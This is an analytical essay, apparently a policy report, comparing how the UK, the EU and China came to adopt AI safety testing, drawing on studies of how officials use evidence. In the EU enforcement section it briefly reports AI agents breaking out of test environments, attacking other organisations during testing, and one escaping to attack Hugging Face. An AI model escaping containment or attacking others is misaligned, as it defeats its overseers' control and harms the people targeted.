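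By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham had gone further than the AI minister had in August. He read MPs a letter from the institute, whose staff believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to Lynch and Corbett in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

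The institute's scientific standing helped it get the Prime Minister's attention, as the scientific-authority view predicts. But a cyberattack that Burnham described as AI-enabled had also just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and the attack may have made the letter more persuasive. Burnham has not yet committed the government to a law that would guarantee the institute access to models.

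Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should become less dependent on early access. It already publishes Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use. They propose that it also help set testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and transport. The existing UK Accreditation Service could then certify British firms to carry out the tests. A public body buying an AI system can make testing a condition of the contract, so testing would not depend on a developer volunteering an unreleased model.

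## The view that existing laws and agencies decide

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan for Britain would add AI testing to things the state already does, such as accrediting inspection firms and writing public contracts. Some people think testing proposals generally succeed this way. In their view, a government adopts a test when one of its agencies already has the staff and legal powers to require it and companies already know the procedure. If someone must first create the agency, write the standard or train the inspectors, the proposal is delayed, even if the evidence for it is strong.

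In the multiple streams theory, Kingdon's followers say that a shock opens a window for whichever solution is ready. The view that existing laws and agencies decide offers a reason why some solutions are ready. It also predicts that agencies will prefer the tests closest to what they already check. The European Union and China, which both have binding rules on AI testing, are good places to look for this pattern, but the most careful measurements of it come from studies of letters that American cities sent to their residents.

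### What American cities did with their own experiments

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that uses behavioural science to improve public services. Most of the trials took place between 2015 and 2019, and each tested the wording or design of a letter, email or similar message. In one trial, the city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler version, then counted who paid within three months. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

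Cities had good reason to use these results, because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and lawyers and communications teams had cleared them before the trials began. DellaVigna and colleagues then spent a year contacting all 67 city departments involved, and found that the departments had used the new messages after the trials in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

| Feature of the trial | Adoption without it | Adoption with it |
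|---|---|---|
| The new message had a positive, statistically significant effect | 25% | 30% |
| The effect was in the largest third (compared with the smallest third) | 17% | 38% |
| The city was larger than the median | 22% | 32% |
| An outside programme had certified the city as "data-driven" | 24% | 30% |
| A city employee who worked on the trial was still there | 19% | 33% |
| The city already sent a message of this kind before the trial | 12% | 67% |

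Only the last difference, between existing and new messages, was statistically significant. Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, most of them researchers, to forecast the results. On average, the forecasters expected this difference to be 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia and divide adoption into two decisions. A department first decides whether to send a message, which takes staff, a mailing list and a place in someone's yearly schedule. It then decides what the message should say, which is easy to change. A city that already sends a yearly reminder has made the first decision, but if it created the reminder for the trial, nobody has the job of sending it again.

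The data fit this account in two ways. When cities did not adopt a new message, they sent nothing afterwards, rather than a different version. Where a message already existed, cities adopted 90% of the statistically significant improvements and 45% of the others. That group had only 21 trials, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that officials act on evidence once they have a routine in which to use it.

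The cost of printing and postage cannot explain the gap, because the gap was almost the same for online messages. The general competence of a city's government cannot explain it either, because the gap persisted when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. When they surveyed city staff about what would help them adopt a successful message, the staff put priority from senior decision-makers first and rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful.

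### How far the finding carries over

DellaVigna and colleagues found signs of the same pattern elsewhere. Among projects the US aid agency funded in poorer countries, those using an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper. In an experiment with Brazilian mayors, evidence about tax reminder letters seemed to persuade a larger share of the cities that already sent letters. That estimate is imprecise, and another model fits the data about as well.

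Safety evaluations differ from reminder letters in important ways. A city can change its own letter without asking anyone, while a government that wants to test a frontier model needs the cooperation of a company that may be in another country. The cities had also settled political and legal objections in advance, which governments rarely manage with AI. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers may be higher in other settings. Inertia slowed adoption in the cities but did not make it impossible. In about a fifth of the trials, staff reported using similar wording elsewhere or running more experiments, and this looser adoption did not depend on an existing message.

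The study still offers some evidence on the idea that governments respond to tests that fit their own setting. Each city tested its own message on its own residents, so all 73 trials fitted their setting, yet 53 led to no adoption. The adopted messages differed from the rest mainly in fitting the department's routine. A hospital test or a national-language test might likewise produce a useful result that no agency has the job of acting on.

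### Product safety law as Europe's template

When the EU regulates dangerous goods, it usually puts broad requirements in a law, leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, and makes the manufacturer show that the product complies before selling it. The European Commission applied this method to AI when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

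The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, which the European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces, a company shows that it meets them by one of three routes, depending on the type of system.

When an AI system is part of a product already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, the product's usual assessment also covers the AI requirements. The outside inspectors who already check such products, called notified bodies, can check the AI too if they have the necessary competence. Makers of most other high-risk systems need only assess themselves. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have fully followed harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they need a notified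 body.

Under *Annex VI* of the Act, a company assesses its own AI system in three parts, and no outsider needs to see any of this work before the system goes on sale. The company verifies that its quality management system (its internal procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

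The outside route for biometric systems, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out, is much more demanding:

1. The company gives a notified body the documentation for its quality management system and for each AI system it covers.
2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
3. It examines the AI system's documentation, with full access to training and test data where it needs this. It may ask for more tests, and if the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own.
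4. If every other reasonable method fails, it can obtain access to the trained model itself, including its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again.
6. It then audits the company periodically, and decides whether any change to the system calls for a new assessment.

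Voluntary testing has trouble dealing with bad results and new versions of a model, and the last two steps address both. Britain's institute can only advise the developer in either case. European product inspectors have long refused certificates and reassessed modified goods, so legislators could borrow these powers instead of inventing them.

### Standards that came late

The product method depends on standards. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, and a standard specifies how to measure accuracy and document the result. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following an approved standard also shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who then have to show that the company's system breaks the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data,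 human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint AI committee had been working since June 2021.

The committee fell badly behind. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on AI standards gives three causes: the subject was complex, the committee was unusually large and had to reach consensus, and the Act contained requirements that no existing international standard covered. One such requirement was quality management. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already described how to manage AI in an organisation, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new standard.

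In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

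The first standard, on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said, "This standard changes everything." It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, more than two months after the first high-risk rules had been due to start on 2 August. The standard covers a company's procedures, so it does not specify how accurate a hospital supplier's system has to be.

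### The postponement of 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates and agreed on them on 7 May 2026. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to start.

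The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the amending law, gives the official reason for the changes. Compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. This is almost exactly what the existing-agencies view predicts. The EU had a familiar method but lacked the parts that had to be new for AI, so the rules that relied on those parts stalled.

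Critics instead said the deal showed Europe "caving to Big Tech", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026). There was lobbying, though some of the best documented was for European industry. Jordamøn's *LLMs on Lockdown* (2026) reports that the talks nearly collapsed over industrial AI, and that the German Chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pressed to exempt products already covered by safety laws from the Act altogether, with support from France and Italy.

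Both explanations probably hold in part. The standards were late, but that did not force the EU to postpone. Most makers of stand-alone systems could have assessed their own systems without a harmonised standard, though with more legal uncertainty, and the Act allowed the Commission to write substitute specifications. The missing standards gave governments that already wanted to cut costs for business a respectable reason to wait.

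The compromise on industrial AI also fits the view. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), machinery is now exempt from the Act's direct application, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements under the existing machinery law. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where the product's own law already contains similar ones. German manufacturers still face testing, but they moved some of it to laws and inspectors they already knew.

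### The separate track for general-purpose models

Product law was a poor template for a model such as GPT-6, because the model has no single intended use for an inspector to test it against. The EU AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

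In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that turns these duties into concrete steps. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets its legal duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Code's main terms. Signatories test for four kinds of catastrophe: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might reach it. They also run lighter evaluations at set points, for instance when a developer has used a certain amount of computing power or widened access to the model. Signatories report an incident that seriously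 disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and corrections, and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when the documents are not enough to determine whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the AI Office's scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says the panel has 60 independent experts.

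The European Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch what the testers do. When it appoints outside experts, it considers whether they have had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Britain's institute has none of these powers, and an Australian parliamentary committee has only recommended that evaluators there get employee-like access.

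The AI Office used its powers within weeks, sending its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about security, monitoring and whether independent outsiders had evaluated the models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and a Commission spokesman told reporters that it was time for the developers to get their house in order, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

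The summer's incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the agents that attacked other organisations while still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A court may have to decide which interpretation is correct.

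In early December Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the companies' answers.

This second track does not fit well with the simplest version of the existing-agencies view. The rules based on decades of product law were delayed by a year or more, while the rules that needed a new office and a new code started on schedule. The number of organisations that had to act probably explains much of this. The high-risk rules needed standards in ten areas, authorities in 27 countries and enough competent inspectors. The rules for general-purpose models needed one code and one office inside the Commission, which already ran investigations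 and imposed fines under its other digital laws. In July 2026, for example, it fined Google €890 million for breaking EU rules on digital markets. Starting on time therefore seems to depend on whether somebody can already carry out the whole task, including the routine parts, and not on the age of the legal method.

### China's assessment and registration of AI services

China had binding rules for generative AI much sooner. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues summarise Article 17 as requiring providers whose services have "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities" to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before release. In practice, this covers chatbots and similar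 services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do.

Article 17 refers providers to a filing procedure in rules that took effect in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed. Officials could therefore add chatbots to a system that already collected information about companies' algorithms. They did not need a new agency, because the Cyberspace Administration already supervised online content.

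That work also determines what a provider must show. Its model has to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individuals' rights, deal fairly in commercial settings, and be adequately transparent and reliable. In April 2025 a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, set test criteria with numerical thresholds for these aims. It covers 31 categories of risk, grouped under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Besides testing before release, it covers the selection of training data and the monitoring of the service afterwards. The standard is formally only recommended, but it sets out how to pass an assessment that the law requires.

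China imposed the duty in 2023 and issued the national standard 20 months later, while the EU postponed its duty because the standards were not ready. Chinese providers therefore had to accept more uncertainty about what the regulator wanted. China's speed reflects its political system as well as its earlier filing rules, since European companies have more ways to challenge an authority in court and European governments have to bargain with a parliament and with one another.

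### Content control and catastrophic risk

In a content test, the tester asks a service questions and counts the answers that break a rule, so a model can pass by learning to refuse. Refusals are much weaker evidence in a capability test, which testers may run with the safeguards removed. A chatbot that declines every forbidden political question may still be very good at finding weaknesses in a company's network. A model too weak to threaten anyone could also fail the Chinese assessment because its output is discriminatory or unreliable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address content and ordinary security harms, although they consider the rules a foundation for testing more severe threats.

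Chinese officials have recognised those threats. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and a state cybersecurity centre updated that September, names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks, but it is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute reported that it had examined 15 Chinese models that write code and judged two of them high-risk, partly because of how often they helped non-experts produce complete attack code. The examination was research and was not a condition of release.

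Companies and researchers have done some of this work voluntarily. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models' safety before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication, but it has not published the results. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain.

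Pressure to do more has continued. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommends evaluations of dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A mainly Chinese group wrote it, with contributions from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and it does not represent any government's position. It also assessed 24 countries and found most better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

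### Comparing the two

| | EU rules for high-risk systems | EU rules for general-purpose models | China's rules for generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Proposed in 2021; apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Code published in 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Issued in August 2023; national standard in April 2025 |
| Who has to comply | Makers of systems for listed uses or regulated products | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable | Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
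| What the tests cover | Whether a system works properly and fairly in its intended use | Whether a model could cause large-scale harm | Whether a service's output is lawful, fair and reliable |
| Who checks | Usually the maker; a notified body for some systems | The developer; the AI Office can evaluate models itself | The provider, with review by the regulator before release |

Neither case proves that existing institutions cause adoption. China's leaders care a great deal about controlling information, which could explain both the earlier filing rules and their quick extension to chatbots. DellaVigna and colleagues faced a similar problem, because departments that already sent letters might have differed from the others in hidden ways. They dealt with it partly by comparing trials within the same city. The nearest equivalent here is to compare proposals within the same country.

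Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese officials wrote concerns about both content and catastrophic abilities into policy. Content tests became compulsory under an agency that already supervised content, while tests for catastrophic abilities had no such agency and remained guidance. This fits the view well, although the result would have been the same if leaders had cared more about content from the start. In the EU, comparing the two tracks suggests that a working enforcer and a short list of things to build made the difference. Existing law can also be an argument for doing nothing, as when Britain's technology department answered calls for a frontier AI bill by saying that existing law already covered AI.

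Zhang and colleagues apply this view in their recommendations for China, presenting safety tests to regulators as something the country's own disaster planning already calls for. China's Emergency Response Law divides disasters into four phases, starting with prevention and early warning, and the standards committee has already applied these phases to AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, test for those abilities at fixed intervals and commit in advance to safeguards. They place these steps in the prevention and early warning phases. They also cite the EU's Code of Practice, which contains similar tests, as evidence of a growing international consensus.

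## Does local testing count for more than academic standing?

Zhang and colleagues gave Chinese regulators two arguments for frontier safety tests, that the tests fit the country's own emergency law and that a growing international consensus supports them. Advocates elsewhere often combine the two. This is sensible, but it leaves it unclear which argument persuades officials. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure the effect of each in experiments, mostly with officials who run schools, city services and aid programmes.

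The two views lead to different predictions about how these officials should behave.

| What an official compares | If academic standing counts for more | If local fit counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| A study from the official's own country and a similar one from abroad | The country makes little difference | The home study carries more weight |
| A randomised trial and a weaker kind of study | The trial carries much more weight | The method matters less than the place |
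| The opinions of researchers and of other officials | Researchers persuade more | Fellow officials persuade more |
| One finding under different letterheads | A famous university persuades most | A body close to the official persuades most |

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to a programme by lottery and compare them with those who missed out. Scientists usually regard this as the strongest way to show that a programme caused a result.

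### The price of a local recommendation

Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, surveyed people at five workshops that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank ran between 2018 and 2023. Some were government officials from low- and middle-income countries who managed or evaluated programmes, and the others mostly worked for the two banks. Each person saw several pairs of imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment, labelled only A and B, and recommended one from each pair.

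Every programme came with a study. The researchers varied the study's method, location, margin of error and result (a rise in enrolment of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points). They also varied whether a local expert recommended the programme.

Because the result varied too, Vivalt and colleagues could work out how large an effect people would give up for each of the other features. In the February 2024 draft, each extra point of enrolment multiplied the odds that an official would choose a programme by 1.050, and a local expert's recommendation multiplied them by 1.298, so the recommendation was worth about 5.4 points of enrolment. In the final version, they put it at 5.0.

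The table gives the final estimates for a sample of 156 people, from a talk by one of the researchers, Vivalt (2025), in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*. Standard errors, which measure uncertainty, are in brackets. As a rough rule, an estimate is reliably different from zero if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Feature | Worth to officials, in points of enrolment | Worth to bank and aid staff |
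|---|---|---|
| A local expert recommends the programme | 5.0 (2.8) | 2.0 (1.1) |
| The study comes from the same country, not another region | 5.8 (3.0) | 7.6 (2.1) |
| The study is a randomised trial, not an observational study | 5.3 (3.4) | 4.7 (2.2) |
| The margin of error is 1 point, not 10 | 1.2 (2.2) | 5.1 (1.5) |

Suppose an official has to choose a programme for a district with 10,000 school-age children. Free school lunches raised enrolment by 8 points in one study, which would mean 800 more pupils here. Text messages to parents raised it by 4 points in a similar study, which would mean 400 more, but a local expert recommends them. The average official gives that recommendation as much weight as 5 points of enrolment, so would rate the text messages as if they had achieved 9 points and choose them over the lunches. The district would then enrol 400 fewer pupils than it would have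 with the lunches. If the text messages had achieved only 2 points, the official would have rated them at 7 and chosen the lunches.

If the study of the text messages also came from the official's own country, and the study of the lunches from another part of the world, the two local advantages would add up to 10.8 points. The average official would then choose the text messages even if they had achieved nothing and the lunches had achieved 10 points. This may overstate the combined advantage, because it assumes the two add up in full. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant overlap between them, but their sample was too small to rule it out.

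These are large sacrifices, since the median rise in enrolment across 36 programmes that pay families to keep their children in school was 5.1 points. A local recommendation is therefore worth about as much as a typical programme. Officials may still have good reasons to distrust evidence from elsewhere. In earlier research, Vivalt found that using the average of past studies to predict the result of a similar new one gets even the direction right only about 60% of the time.

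The experiment gives less support to the local view than its headline suggests. Officials valued a randomised trial about as highly as a local recommendation, and the three largest estimates for officials are too imprecise to rank. When Vivalt and colleagues combined officials with bank and aid staff, a study from the same country was worth 6.7 points and a randomised trial 4.8, both reliably above zero. The "local expert" label also mixes being local with having academic standing, since a professor at the national university would count as one. The experiment didn't include a recommendation from an eminent foreign researcher, which would have tested academic standing directly.

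### Education officials, mayors and city staff

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, surveyed 2,079 staff of state and local education agencies in the United States. Each chose five times between two studies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, without seeing the findings. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study from the same kind of area as their own, such as a city or the countryside. A large difference in poverty between the study's pupils and their own put them off even more. They also preferred larger studies, but showed no significant preference for randomised trials, although federal law ranks trials as the strongest evidence.

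The evidence so far favours the local view, but the second half of the survey favours the scientists. Nakajima asked the officials to predict how charter schools would affect maths scores in an unnamed city. Some were then shown a forecast by other officials, and others an estimate by researchers. On average, officials moved 24.8% of the way towards their peers' forecast and 35.5% of the way towards the researchers' estimate. Nearly 60% had said they would most like to see the researchers' figure, and 34% their peers'. However, the peers were strangers from other districts, so they had no special knowledge of the city.

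The researchers' influence lasted only when someone explained their work. Six weeks later, officials who had seen only the estimate gave it a weight of 7.2%, while those who had also read a short, plain account of how the researchers reached it gave it 20.2%. Neither group became significantly more likely to rank charter schools as a high priority for their own agencies.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that offered 764 Brazilian municipal officials, nearly half of them mayors, the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and stated the most they would give up to learn a result. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and they offered about 9% more for a large study than for a small one. They offered no more for a study from Colombia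 or Jamaica, where incomes are similar to Brazil's, than for an American one, and it did not change their beliefs more. None of the studies came from Brazil, so the experiment does not show how officials would have treated a study from their own country.

Hjort and colleagues also measured what governments did. They invited a random selection of mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Attending raised the share of towns using such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32%, when measured 15 to 24 months later. A trusted association of Brazilian municipalities hosted the session and researchers from well-known universities helped to organise it, so it combined local trust with academic standing.

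The largest recent experiment suggests that officials care more about whether a programme fits local politics and resources than about where it was studied. The People Lab, a Harvard research group that studies government, emailed 227,721 American city and county employees in November 2025, and 1,713 took part. They chose between programmes on evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, each described by 15 features. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports that participants were 28 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Political support added 8.9 points compared with political opposition. Being able to use the city's existing staff, budget or schemes added 5.4 points. Evidence from a randomised trial added only 2.2 points compared with evidence from a focus group, which was not statistically significant, and the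 place where the study was done mattered little.

These employees seem to have cared much more about whether a programme would work with their council and staff than about where the evidence came from. This matches DellaVigna and colleagues' finding that cities adopted new letters mainly where they already sent old ones.

The weak result for location may be partly due to the study's design. Vivalt's officials compared their own country with other parts of the world, while the American employees imagined working for a fictional place called Cityville, where they could have no local knowledge. The response rate was 0.7%, so those who took part may also differ from other employees.

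Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a smaller American experiment in which 232 elected local officials read either strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, drawn from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence, drawn from small studies or anecdotes, hardly changed it. Unlike the People Lab's participants, these officials did not have to weigh the evidence against cost, staffing and the council's mood. Scientific strength may persuade officials when they consider it alone but matter less when they must also weigh those practical concerns.

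### The same finding under different letterheads

*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) kept the evidence the same and varied who sent it, whereas the surveys above all varied the evidence. In an earlier randomised trial, improving the Wikipedia pages of Spanish towns had raised overnight stays by 9%. García-Hombrados and colleagues randomly divided 5,678 Spanish municipalities into six groups and, in 2022, told five of the groups about this finding.

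Three groups received the same policy brief. For one group, it came from a think tank on the same side of politics as the local government, for another from a think tank on the opposite side, and for the third from a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), which has no obvious place in Spanish politics. Two more groups received a newspaper article from a friendly or an opposed newspaper. The sixth group received nothing. The researchers then checked which towns' Wikipedia pages gained the recommended changes over the next seven months.

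| Who sent the policy brief | Towns whose pages gained the recommended changes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.6% |
| A think tank on the opposite side | 2.7% |
| A professor at the LSE | 3.5% |
| A think tank on the same side | 4.2% |

Only the friendly think tank's brief had a statistically reliable effect. The LSE brief's effect was a little over half as large, and was not statistically distinguishable from no brief or from the friendly one. The evidence sent to all five groups was both local and scientifically respectable, because the trial had taken place in Spain and every email mentioned that the research had appeared in a prominent international journal. Its influence still seems to have depended on whether the town's politicians trusted the sender.

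In a later survey of 1,600 local politicians about a different policy, those who received evidence from a neutral institution changed their beliefs as much as those who received it from a friendly one. Together, the two results are weak evidence that a respected neutral body can convince officials more easily than it can get them to act, but the difference in action is too uncertain to be sure. Before the results came out, 84 researchers overestimated the influence of both sources, predicting on average that 28% of towns would act on the LSE brief and 34% on one from a friendly source.

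### What may not carry over to AI

None of these experiments concerns AI. The findings probably carry over best to ordinary uses, such as a hospital chatbot. Hospital staff can count patients, records and mistakes, and a local doctor may know why a tool that works elsewhere would fail in their hospital. Frontier testing differs in several ways.

A school inspector may have watched ten enrolment schemes succeed or fail in the same province, but nobody has that kind of experience with AI-assisted biological attacks. A frontier model also has much the same abilities in Nairobi as in London. Local knowledge helps with some questions, such as which power companies run old software, but it cannot show what the model can do.

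Catastrophic risks are also rare, so testers cannot give an official the figure that most influenced the People Lab's participants. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated network, officials still do not know how many real attacks a testing rule would prevent. They then have to rely on other signals, but the experiments do not show which ones. The People Lab's participants rated a study as more scientifically sound when its effect was large, although nothing else about it had changed. If officials judge AI tests the same way, they will trust an alarming result more than a reassuring one, regardless of how good either test was.

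The officials in these experiments could see how a study worked and where it took place. A government that tests whether AI models can help with weapons may keep its methods and results secret, in which case most legislators will know only who ran the tests and what the testers concluded. Their position is closer to that of the Spanish towns, where trust in the sender mattered.

Most people in the experiments were managers or local politicians choosing a cheap service to offer, whereas ministers deciding on AI safety testing need developers' cooperation.

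*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the one large field experiment on AI policy itself. Working with a leading AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Engagement, measured by link clicks and webinar sign-ups, was 28% higher for emails with expert information and 34% higher for emails with a story than for emails that only described the think tank. The gap between the first two was too small to favour either. Expertise can therefore win legislators' attention on AI, but the experiment did not compare local evidence with evidence from elsewhere.

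### What policy staff want from AI tests

Interviews offer more direct evidence about AI, though from very few people. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Only three of them, two research scientists and a senior manager, worked in policy. Interviewees in all fields used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved.

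Interviewees in policy and product development generally found that benchmarks, sometimes including their own, could not settle important decisions. One policy researcher explained that a ranking does not help a government that needs to know what a model can do in absolute terms. This researcher had worked with specialists to write questions and grading rules, because it is hard to test a skill that the tester lacks. Many interviewees wanted tests closer to real use, which supports giving local testing more weight. But they also wanted expert judgement, and three people are too few to represent governments.

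Later work has not filled the gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on 12 interviews, some with staff who run evaluations at a North American government agency to inform policymakers. The researchers recruited people through their own networks. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a governance expert says that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

Officials might be able to get local information from general tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish a model's answer to every question as well as its total score. A health ministry could then pick out the questions that resemble its own cases and see how the model handled them. This would show how much of a well-known benchmark is relevant to the country's patients, though it would not replace a test with those patients.

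The supply of research also affects which tests governments can adopt. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five leading companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes issues in real-world use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

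Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. The most visibly respected research is therefore mostly about models in the laboratory, and it comes from the firms that governments want to check. An official who would prefer a respected study of AI in local clinics may find that none exists. If that official then adopts a laboratory test, it is hard to tell from that choice which kind of evidence they valued more.

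Strauss and colleagues used a language model and keyword searches to sort the papers, so the percentages are approximate. Their sample also leaves out governments' own work, such as Singapore's pilot.

### Why government testing confuses the comparison

State testing bodies such as Britain's institute have both local testing and academic standing, which the experiments try to separate, so their influence cannot show which one persuades ministers. Sorting cases from several governments by these two qualities does not answer the question either.

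| | Modest academic standing | High academic standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitted to a country or use** | Singapore's pilot led to voluntary guidance and a testing programme | California's expert group influenced a binding law; Britain's institute gained access to most frontier models but no legal powers |
| **General** | No clear case | The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues won endorsement of its findings |

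These cases don't establish that a proposal needs both local testing and academic standing to get far, because they differ in too many other ways. Singapore wanted to attract companies, California is home to many of the developers, and the International AI Safety Report did not propose anything that a government could adopt.

Adoption may also help create an institute's academic standing and local fit. The British government decided to pay for testing first, and the money let its institute hire prominent scientists and design tests around national needs. Comparing more countries would not separate cause from effect, because governments that already care about AI safety will tend to have better institutes.

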